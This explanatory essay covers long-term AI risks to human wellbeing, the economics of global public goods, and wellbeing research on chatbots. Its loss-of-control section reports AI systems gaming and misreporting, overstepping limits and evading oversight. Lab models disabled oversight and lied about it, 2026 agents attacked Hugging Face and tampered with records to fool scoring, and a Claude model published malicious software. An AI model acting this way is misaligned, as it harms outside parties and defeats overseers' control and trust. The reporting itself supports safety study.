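# Long-term risks of AI to human wellbeing and the case for global public goods in AI development

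## What is the argument, and what is a global public good?

Supporters of global public goods in artificial intelligence (AI) development argue that advanced AI could damage human wellbeing for a very long time, and that companies and individual countries will do too little to prevent this. They want governments to supply certain goods for the whole world, above all safety research, and to spread AI's benefits widely. Versions of the argument appear in academic papers, in United Nations (UN) discussions and in a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists. The term "global public good" comes from economics, where its meaning is narrower than in most speeches about AI.

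### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable when somebody can keep others from using it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, the philosopher Julian Reiss contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number of people can enjoy. A streetlight is non-excludable because whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from benefiting. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson defined "collective consumption" goods by non-rivalry alone, and Richard Musgrave added non-excludability a few years later. Economists now usually use "public good" only for goods that are neither rival nor excludable.

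Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

| Kind of good | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | Yes | A sandwich | An hour of computing time on an AI chip |
| Club | No | Yes | A subscription journal | A safety test that a company shows only to its partners |
| Common | Yes | No | Fish in the ocean | Volunteer moderators' time on an open forum that fills with AI-written posts |
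| Public | No | No | A stable climate | A safety test that a company has published |

A company can turn a safety test from a club good into a public good just by publishing it. Goods often shift between categories. Radio was a public good when anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology has since let broadcasters exclude people who don't pay. A patent similarly lets its holder exclude others from using an idea.

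A single activity can also involve several kinds of good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that safety work uses computing power, money and specialised staff, which are rival and excludable, while the knowledge it produces is often a public good. Reiss similarly distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which anyone can use, from any particular steam engine.

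Nobody can opt out of a public good. People who want more or less national defence than their country provides still get the same amount as their neighbours. The overall danger from AI is shared in the same way, so a person who has never used AI faces the same chance of a worldwide catastrophe as the engineers who build it. Because people benefit from a public good whether or not they pay, each has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this free-riding, and it is why they expect markets to supply too little of such goods.

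### From public finance to AI

Samuelson was writing about government spending within one country. *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts how his two-and-a-half-page paper drew strong criticism but launched a field of research.

The idea of a global public good reached world politics largely through the UN Development Programme, which published *Global Public Goods*, a collection edited by Kaul, Grunberg and Stern, in 1999. Its main observation was that much of what rich countries called aid had little to do with poverty and went to problems such as the ozone hole, climate change, HIV and financial volatility. The editors called this work "global housekeeping". They defined a global public good by its reach across countries, groups of people and generations. A good qualifies only if it at least meets present needs without closing off options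 for later generations. The reference to generations makes the concept attractive to people who worry about lasting harm from AI.

The editors also asked why the world neglects such goods. Stampfer (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, summarises their answer as three gaps. The jurisdictional gap is the mismatch between global problems and national governments. The participation gap is that affected people are left out of decisions, and the incentive gap is that countries have too little reason to cooperate.

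In a sequel, *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2003) tried to estimate the cost of this neglect. They compared an annual cost of $1,138 billion from Africa's excess burden of communicable disease with $93 billion a year for tackling excess disease, but warned that these figures fell short of a proper cost-benefit analysis. Advocates of AI safety later adopted the same reasoning, comparing a large avoidable loss with the much smaller cost of action.

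The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a related idea to AI in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom's "common good principle", reproduced in the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, holds that developers should build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. "Common good" has its everyday meaning here, not the economic one that covers fish stocks. Bostrom saw an advantage in agreeing early, because before anyone knows who will gain most from cooperation, nobody has a strong reason to hold out for better terms. But few people think the matter important that early.

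In a later chapter, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears a share of the risk from superintelligence whether or not she agrees to it, so they argue that fairness requires giving her some share of the benefits if things go well.

The phrase "global public good" became a slogan of AI policy in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met governance specialists in Venice from 6 to 8 September. The meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West. Bengio wrote about AI's long-term risks again in a 2025 essay.

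IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that people could lose control of advanced AI or use it maliciously, with catastrophic results for everyone. Because these risks are global, the signatories argue, the world must recognise AI safety as a global public good. They called for national safety authorities to agree on how to register models, report incidents and plan for emergencies. Developers of the most capable models would have to make a convincing case that the models are safe before releasing them, and independent auditors would check the work. The signatories also wanted international funds for independent research, growing to "a significant fraction" of what the world spends on AI research and development. The version printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the magazine *Noema*, puts that fraction at a third.

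### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, these strands make an argument with six premises:

1. Advanced AI could harm human wellbeing lastingly.
2. Avoiding that harm is worth a great deal, both to people alive now and to later generations.
3. Companies and countries, left to themselves, supply too little of what would avoid it.
4. The world can share some of the means of avoiding it, above all safety research.
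5. Everyone has a claim to AI's benefits.
6. Sharing the benefits also lowers the risk.

The conclusion is that governments should pay jointly for shareable safety work and should deliberately widen access to what AI produces.

Each premise can fail even if the others hold. Someone may take the danger of lasting harm seriously but think companies will deal with it, since a firm whose product causes disasters loses its customers. Someone else may agree that companies neglect safety but doubt that safety research can be shared, because some of it also helps make AI systems more powerful. The value of avoiding harm also depends partly on whose wellbeing counts. Bostrom makes this point about open AI development in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where he observes that the long-run verdict may depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or to add up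 wellbeing across all future ones.

The safety half of the argument does not need the sharing half. If AI is dangerous, and if governments can pay for research that reduces the danger, they have a reason to do so even if nobody owes anybody a share of the profits. The claim to benefits can likewise stand alone, because one can think it unjust for a few countries to keep the gains from a perfectly safe technology. (Bostrom and colleagues' own version is an exception: the girl in Azerbaijan is owed something because others have put her at risk.)

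The premise that sharing makes the world safer joins the two halves of the argument. It is also the premise with the worst consequences if it is false. If wider access put dangerous systems into more hands, fairness and safety would conflict, and a government that accepted the rest of the argument would have to choose between them.

### Three claims under one name

Three similar-sounding claims need different evidence: that AI is a global public good, that AI safety is a global public good, and that the world should govern AI as if it were one.

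Diplomats often apply the term "global public good" to AI itself. The *Manhattan Declaration* (2024), which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed in the same month as the Venice statement, includes a point headed "Fostering AI as a global public good". In 2026 Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, co-chair of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said that "we must start transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", as IT-Online reported.

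The claim is false as a description of today's most capable systems. A trained model is a file, and copying it takes nothing from anyone who already has it, so the model is non-rival. But its developer can keep the file secret and charge for access, which makes it a club good. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, come much closer to being public goods, and the UN-backed Digital Public Goods initiative has promoted open AI models since 2019. Running these models still requires chips and electricity, which are private goods. Tammsaar's word "transforming" is more accurate than the declaration's heading because it implies that governments have yet to create public AI.

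The Venice statement is about AI safety, which fits the definition of a global public good well. If the chance of an AI catastrophe falls, it falls for everybody, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. The signatories distinguished safety from the technology itself, asking states to cooperate on safety as a field "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over what AI can do.

The definition may be too easy to meet, though. In *Global Public Goods: Critique of a UN Discourse*, Long and Woolley (2009) argue that almost anything looks public when described abstractly enough. Everyone can have health without making others ill, but a surgeon cannot operate on two patients at once, and a hospital can turn people away. Kaul and colleagues had tried to link abstract goods to concrete institutions by calling peace or financial stability "final" public goods and the institutions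 that serve them "intermediate" ones. Long and Woolley regard this as sleight of hand, since most of those institutions are club goods or local goods at best.

Their objection also applies to AI. Safety is non-rival, but a team of auditors that can inspect only one laboratory at a time is rival. The objection does not refute the Venice claim, but it limits what follows from it, because working on safety does not automatically make an institute or fund a public good. Published research fits the definition better than most candidates, since others can copy a laboratory's published test at almost no cost, even if they need money and staff to run it.

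The claim about governing rests on what governments choose to make public. In the 2003 sequel, Kaul and colleagues distinguish goods that could easily be public from goods that policy has made public. Basic education is the standard example. Classrooms fill up and schools can refuse pupils, yet most countries have chosen to open schools to everyone. Someone could similarly accept that AI is a club good and urge governments to make it available to all. That argument would need separate reasons, such as fairness or mutual advantage, because the economic definition of a public good doesn't include a reason to make a good public.

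Kaul and colleagues also judge how public a good is by who consumes it, who takes part in decisions about it, and who gets the net benefits. AI risk is much more public by the first measure than by the second, because everyone is exposed to it but a small number of companies and governments make the decisions.

People often switch, without noticing, between different claims about which part of AI is a global public good. Gardels introduced the Venice recommendations as common ground for "regulating AI as a global public good", although the signatories had applied the phrase only to safety. Blomquist and colleagues compared four documents from 2024 and found that each focused on a different good. The Venice statement was about safety measures, and the Manhattan Declaration, as they read it, was about scientific knowledge. A Chinese report released in Shanghai treated the ability to govern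 AI as the public good, while a UN advisory body included all of these and added infrastructure for poorer countries. Because of this confusion, a government might agree that safety tests should be free to all and then find that others think it has endorsed universal access to powerful models.

### What "wellbeing" can mean

The first premise is that AI could harm wellbeing, and philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. In 1984 Derek Parfit divided the main theories into three groups. On the pleasure view, or hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On the preference view, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. On the list view, certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Survey researchers often use a fourth standard, life satisfaction, which is a person's own rating of her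 life as a whole.

If someone gives up most of her friends for an AI companion and enjoys every evening with it, the change is a gain on the pleasure view. It also seems to be a gain on the preference view, though some of its defenders would discount a wish that the product itself had created. If wellbeing is a list of goods that includes friendship, she has lost one of them. Her own rating of her life could rise or fall, and it might return to its earlier level as she gets used to the arrangement.

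The choice of theory also affects the economics. In welfare economics, strictly, all that matters is whether a person prefers one alternative to another, as Reiss notes in *Notes to Public Goods* (2021). By the standard test, a public good is worth supplying when the total people would pay for it exceeds its cost. The value of a statistical life is also based on preferences, since economists infer it from what people pay for small cuts in the risk of death. WELLBYs instead count points of life satisfaction over years. The preference test also has a gap for long-run harm, because people who are not yet born cannot pay for anything, and their interests count only through what living people would pay on their behalf.

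The theories differ most over harms that leave people comfortable. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that human agency, meaning people's real control over their own choices, might be the basic good that AI governance should protect. If people handed every important decision to machines and remained content, they would have suffered a serious loss if freedom is on the list of basic goods, but no loss if only pleasure counts. The theories differ much less over extinction, since it would end pleasure, friendship and satisfaction alike.

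## How could AI lower human wellbeing for a long time?

The first premise of the argument holds only if there is a plausible way for AI to make lives worse and keep them worse. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three dangers from transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake whole societies. Weak actors could use it to cause destructive chaos, strong actors could use it to concentrate power, and people could lose control of the AI systems. Bengio concludes that the world should manage transformative AI as a global public good, whereas the Venice statement applied that phrase only to safety.

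Fourth, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over the work that makes them useful to employers and governments. This would not require a terrorist, dictator or rogue machine.

### What makes a harm last

Most harm from technology is temporary. A company that loses its files to hackers can restore them from a backup, and a translator who loses work to software may find another job. But some harm becomes locked in, meaning that it is very hard to reverse. This tends to happen when the people who would repair the harm are dead or no longer have the power to repair it.

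Extinction is the extreme case, but the number of deaths is a poor guide to how long a harm lasts. An engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, yet the survivors could rebuild within a few generations. A dictatorship with perfect surveillance might kill far fewer people and never end. The term "existential risk" covers both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so people who worry about it may have different futures in mind and want different precautions. Vaccine stockpiles, for example, would help survivors of a pandemic recover but would do nothing for people living under such a dictatorship.

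### Loss of control over AI systems

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest official account of this route. More than 100 experts helped prepare it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control would require three things: systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

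An AI system's tendency to lower human wellbeing could come from misalignment, where the system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. Developers train models on examples and feedback, and a model can learn something unintended from either. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers more accurate.

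A confused agent in a video game is harmless, and a catastrophe would require several more steps. A much more capable system would have to acquire a goal that its developers didn't intend, and behave in tests in a way that hid the problem. Leading models can now often tell a test from real use, which makes the problem easier to hide. A company under pressure from competitors would then connect the system to something important, such as a power grid or the company's own AI research. Finally, people would try to shut the system down and fail, perhaps because it had copied itself to other computers or could attack whoever tried to stop it.

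The harm would be locked in once people could no longer disconnect a system, withdraw its permissions or retrain it. These remedies become harder to use as more hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the system, so people could start losing control well before it becomes impossible to switch off. Experts discuss outcomes ranging from the marginalisation of humanity, which would leave people alive with little say over their future, to its extinction.

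Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, cites a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The worry is therefore common within the field, but the survey is weak evidence about the actual probability, since nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

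Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause loss of control. Some of the behaviours it would involve had appeared in laboratory studies, where models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps towards copying themselves. The judgement was based on evidence published before December 2025, and later events soon made part of it outdated.

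### The break-ins of 2026

The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The following month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked an outside company mainly to learn how the automated scoring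 worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found four break-ins by its own models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up left them connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it identified its mistake, but usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

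These incidents make the early steps towards loss of control much less speculative. Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI's agents organised joint projects that none could have managed alone. The ordinary goal of passing a test was enough to cause harm to outsiders, without anyone giving the models a desire for power.

The later steps remain unproven. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and they tried to tamper with records of their actions, though mainly to fool the scoring software. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The setting was also unusual because the companies had asked the models to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour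 is unlikely in ordinary use.

The harm was also reversible. Scientific American described the disclosed damage at Hugging Face as limited. People could still stop the models, study them and train their successors to behave better. In a simulated version of the worst Anthropic case, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

But people can reverse only the harms they notice. Anthropic didn't find one of its January 2026 incidents until August, after its first search had missed it. One of its newer monitoring systems, tried on the Mythos 5 records, would have missed that break-in because it accepted the model's stated reasoning that nothing was real. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". That seems a fair description of how weak the safeguards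 were, but it would be a mistake to treat the attack as a small version of an AI takeover, because nothing in it shows a system trying to stay in control after its task was over.

### Misuse by people with few resources

Bengio's "weak actors" are people who could not do enormous damage without help, such as members of a small terrorist group or criminal gang. Building a biological weapon, for instance, requires expertise that few people have. If an AI system supplies that expertise, more people can try, and eventually one of them may succeed before defenders can respond.

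In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much these barriers still hold people back. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses, so it is unclear which side will gain more.

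Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. People clearly do attempt these things, but the company's own records can't show how many attempts it missed or how many would have failed anyway.

Of the four routes, this one leads most directly to deaths, but its link to lock-in is the least obvious. Societies have recovered from terrible wars and plagues, so a single attack would permanently damage humanity's prospects only if it killed so many people, or destroyed so much of what they depend on, that the survivors could not rebuild.

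Repeated attacks are a more plausible source of lasting harm. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards, so a dangerous capability could remain available permanently. (According to *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio also sees a political advantage in such models, because they share power more widely.) Fear of the next attack might then persuade voters to accept permanent mass surveillance, so that misuse of AI leads to a concentration of power. Better defences, such as faster vaccine production and sturdier power grids, could prevent this even if the models remain available, because they make an attack less damaging whoever carries it out.

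### Concentration of power

Another route to lower wellbeing is the concentration of power. The most advanced AI systems cost billions of dollars to build, so very few organisations and countries can build them, as Bengio said in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?* If those systems become the main source of economic and military strength, their owners can use that advantage to gain more computing power, customers and political influence.

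Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a scenario in which extreme inequality splits a democratic country into a "permanent underclass and overclass", with the overclass perhaps made up of people who got rich from AI. This could happen through lawful business. In another of its scenarios, somebody seizes power, deliberately using AI to turn a democracy into an authoritarian state.

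Powerful people have often tried to make their position permanent, and so far they have failed. AI might change this by making rulers less dependent on other people. Even totalitarian states have always needed officials, police and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order or join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated security forces would weaken this check. AI could also make surveillance cheap enough to cover everybody and help a government stop protests before they begin. If people cannot strike effectively, organise or win over the army, they lose their usual ways of removing a bad government.

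Until that point, the remedies are familiar: elections, courts, competition law and a free press. Rival companies and countries also obstruct anyone who tries to take control. A company with the best AI model still needs chips, electricity and permission from the state where its data centres stand, so a technical lead doesn't automatically bring political power. Limits on automated policing and military force are much easier to pass while humans would still be the ones enforcing them.

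An AI-supported dictatorship might kill many people, as past dictatorships have, but most of its victims would be alive and suffering from fear, poverty and lost freedom, as would each generation after them. The total harm depends heavily on how long the regime lasts, and nobody has good evidence about how long that would be.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need people to function. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms pay people because they need their labour, and make what people want because people have money to spend. Governments educate citizens and listen to them partly because they need their taxes, skills and military service.

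If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, this dependence fades. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Competition pushes firms to replace workers and to hand decisions to AI, because firms that refuse fall behind.
2. Households lose wages, so less of the economy responds to what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI-run businesses and have less reason to invest in citizens or heed them.
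4. People increasingly get their news, entertainment and company from AI, which makes it harder for them to form and press demands of their own.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

AI could lower human wellbeing for a long time even if nobody intended it and every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Better control over individual systems would therefore not be enough to prevent this.

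The process could end in relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little influence over society's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and then to people being unable to afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

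Some pleasures could stay cheap even as necessities became scarce. Kulveit and colleagues imagine absorbing virtual worlds and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. Whether people who are content but have no influence are badly off depends on whether freedom is part of wellbeing. Either way, their contentment would help make the situation last, because they would see little reason to change it.

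Losses become locked in mainly because they reinforce one another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now rely on the state for income while the state no longer depends on them, so a later government could cut the payments with little harm to itself. A country could instead restrict automation, but it might then fall behind countries that don't. By the time people want to reverse course, they may have lost the bargaining power to do so.

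Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. But they think intervention is possible now, while governments and firms still need people.

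Early evidence is consistent with the first step, but there is little evidence about the later ones. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but other research found falling employment among younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. On one online platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. There are also signs that people lose skills they hand over to AI. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

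We would expect all this equally from an ordinary new technology. Past waves of automation caused real hardship, followed by strong wage growth for many workers. But a period of rising wages wouldn't show that AI will follow the same pattern. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while people still do the tasks that machines can't, then collapse before automation is complete.

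*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios also take for granted that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stopped while firms still needed many human workers, those workers would keep their leverage.

The step from economic uselessness to political powerlessness is the most doubtful one. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can therefore ignore their citizens. But Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, and retired people in many countries have great political influence although they no longer work. These counterexamples are also imperfect, because Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their own army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners. Strong institutions may well protect people who have lost their economic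 value, but this is untested for a whole population at once.

### Does the long run distract from present harms?

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to the attention and money that go to hypothetical superintelligence while existing systems already discriminate against people, spread false information about elections and burden the communities around data centres.

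Critics of the focus on superintelligence object partly to the assumption that it is inevitable. If everyone assumes that superintelligence is coming, the public debate shrinks to how to make it safe, and citizens never get to decide whether they want it or who should build it. These critics also think the focus suits AI companies, which can fund research on a distant catastrophe and look responsible without changing products that harm people today.

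The main philosophical argument Loi and colleagues criticise is that preventing even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present concern, including human rights, because that chance is multiplied by a practically endless number of future people. They reply that the probabilities come from polling experts about unprecedented events, so the calculation is much less precise than it looks. It also gives more weight to dangers that are easy to model. They describe a slower path to disaster in which rights violations erode democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with existential threats.

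This is a good objection to letting a tiny probability and an enormous future settle every question. It has less force against the worry that AI could do grave harm within the lifetimes of people now alive, which matters even without counting endless future generations. Loi and colleagues also wrote before the break-ins of 2026. Bengio, quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* when the international report came out, said that early empirical evidence had made it impossible to dismiss such risks entirely, and the evidence has since grown. The two sides are also close on concentrated power. AlgorithmWatch describes a slow path to disaster through damaged rights and weakened democracy, which could easily appear in a list of long-run scenarios.

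Many measures serve both AI ethics and AI safety, though people often present the two as opposing camps, as Obsolete noted in introducing an interview with Bengio. For example, a legal right to inspect AI companies after an incident would help a firm that wanted to hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and would help just as much in spotting early signs that developers were losing control. METR's investigators instead relied on an invitation from OpenAI. Their agreement let them investigate only the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published findings. Limits on AI surveillance also serve both aims by protecting protesters today and preserving a way to remove a future dictator.

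Work on present harms and work on long-term harms overlap only partly. Research on how to monitor systems far more capable than today's will not help a job applicant rejected by biased software, and an audit for discrimination would not have caught the agents attacking Hugging Face. Governments with limited money and staff will eventually have to choose between such projects. Loi and colleagues concede that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but they think cooperation fails when one side's method guarantees in advance that preventing extinction always takes priority. Without relying on that guarantee, anyone who wants their support for long-run safety work therefore has to show how likely the harm is, how long it would last and what the work would do about it.

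## What can wellbeing research say about AI?

Anyone who argues for long-run safety work also has to show how much worse people's lives would be without it. Wellbeing researchers already make estimates like this for government programmes such as mental health services, and they have recently run experiments on AI.

### Measuring wellbeing for policy

Surveys usually measure life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and a WELLBY is one point on this scale for one person for one year. If a counselling service raises the life satisfaction of 100 people by one point for two years, it produces 200 WELLBYs. A policy that gives somebody an extra year of life at a satisfaction of 7 produces 7 WELLBYs.

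Officials can use WELLBYs to assess spending by dividing a programme's cost by the WELLBYs it produces. If the counselling service costs $400,000, each WELLBY costs $2,000. A government with a fixed budget would fund the programmes with the lowest cost per WELLBY first and continue until the money ran out. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence already does something similar for medical treatments, generally rejecting those that cost more than about $40,000 per year of healthy life. A healthy person might rate her life at 7.5, so this limit is roughly $5,300 per WELLBY.

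Economists traditionally value a benefit by what people would pay for it. This works well for a faster train journey, but people can't buy a childhood free from abuse, so economists can learn little about its value from what people spend. The method also counts a dollar as equally important to rich and poor people. Despite these flaws, few governments use WELLBYs to make decisions. New Zealand's 2019 "Wellbeing Budget" went further than most, but it applied the approach only to new spending.

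### The World Wellbeing Panel's survey

The World Wellbeing Panel is an international group of wellbeing researchers, most of them economists. In February 2025, Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*, asked its members how far they agreed with two statements. Twenty-six members answered:

| Statement | Completely disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Completely agree |
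|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole, progress in AI since 2000 has made people's lives better. | 0 | 5 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Governments must regulate AI strongly if it is to benefit wellbeing in future. | 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

Those who thought AI had improved wellbeing mostly pointed to productivity and medicine. Stephanié Rossouw cited a company that uses AI to screen people for tuberculosis in 24 African countries. Paul Frijters, however, noted that wellbeing had declined since 2010, just as AI was maturing, and thought greater convenience mainly leaves people "more time to want more". Gigi Foster argued that wellbeing comes mostly from relationships and social status, which AI can't provide. Mariano Rojas worried that companies would sell chatbots to lonely people and profit from making them dependent.

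Most members had no firm view on whether AI has helped or harmed wellbeing so far. David Blanchflower saw little evidence either way, and Martin Binder knew of no research that could answer the question. They also had different technologies in mind. Many counted the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, while Conal Smith thought mainly of language models. Chris Barrington-Leigh suspected that if experts can't tell whether AI has helped, the harms may dominate. But their uncertainty could equally mean that AI has had little effect so far, as Arthur Grimes believed.

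Members who favoured regulation often argued that the market for AI doesn't serve its users well. Rojas pointed out that AI companies know a great deal about their customers, who know very little about the product. Kelsey O'Connor expected a few large firms to dominate because bigger AI networks tend to beat smaller ones. Most of the sceptics doubted that regulation would work. Grimes thought officials would always lag well behind the technology, and Daniela Andrén warned that strict rules could shut out smaller firms. Frijters, the only member to disagree completely, argued that people can develop AI anywhere in the world and that countries must use it if their enemies do. That is a good reason to doubt national rules, but supporters of international rules usually make the same argument.

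Only Barrington-Leigh proposed a specific policy, a ban on advertisements that target people using profiles of their past activity. Among the more general suggestions, Mark Fabian described an expert regulator with wide discretion, like a central bank, while Foster preferred public debates run by civic organisations. Several wanted international rules or coordination, but nobody proposed that countries jointly fund safety research.

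### Does using AI make people happier?

The panel answered before researchers had published most of the relevant experiments. A short conversation with a chatbot seems to help lonely people. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research in which chatting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than YouTube or video games did.

The benefit is much harder to find over several weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 new university students who spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

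In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an AI model to make it friendlier or colder. They then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but the effect faded over the month. By the end, emotional health was the same whether people had used a friendly or a cold version, and social health differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. For life satisfaction it is often around two points, so 0.04 would be less than a tenth of a point.) People who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than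 people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. About 23% of participants became more attached to the AI while liking it less.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* describes a similar four-week experiment with 981 people, which found no significant differences between text and voice chatbots or between personal and impersonal conversations. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

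Both experiments mainly compared one kind of AI use with another. To learn whether AI itself makes a difference, researchers need a comparison group that uses it less or not at all. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. The researchers found that the daily conversations made people lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and that these people ate dinner alone more often.

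*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) took the opposite approach. The researchers recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and used a browser extension to block some of them from AI assistants. Those who lost access became less lonely and spent more time with others. The two experiments point to the same conclusion, but participants in both knew which group they were in, and people who believe that chatbots are isolating may have answered accordingly.

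Product design also seems to matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, a generative AI wellbeing app, with 486 students. The app increased positive emotions and reduced loneliness but had no effect on negative emotions. It encouraged students to do things with other people, such as expressing gratitude, which may explain why it succeeded where a friendly chatbot failed. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using Replika, a commercial AI companion, for 21 days had no significant overall effect on social health.

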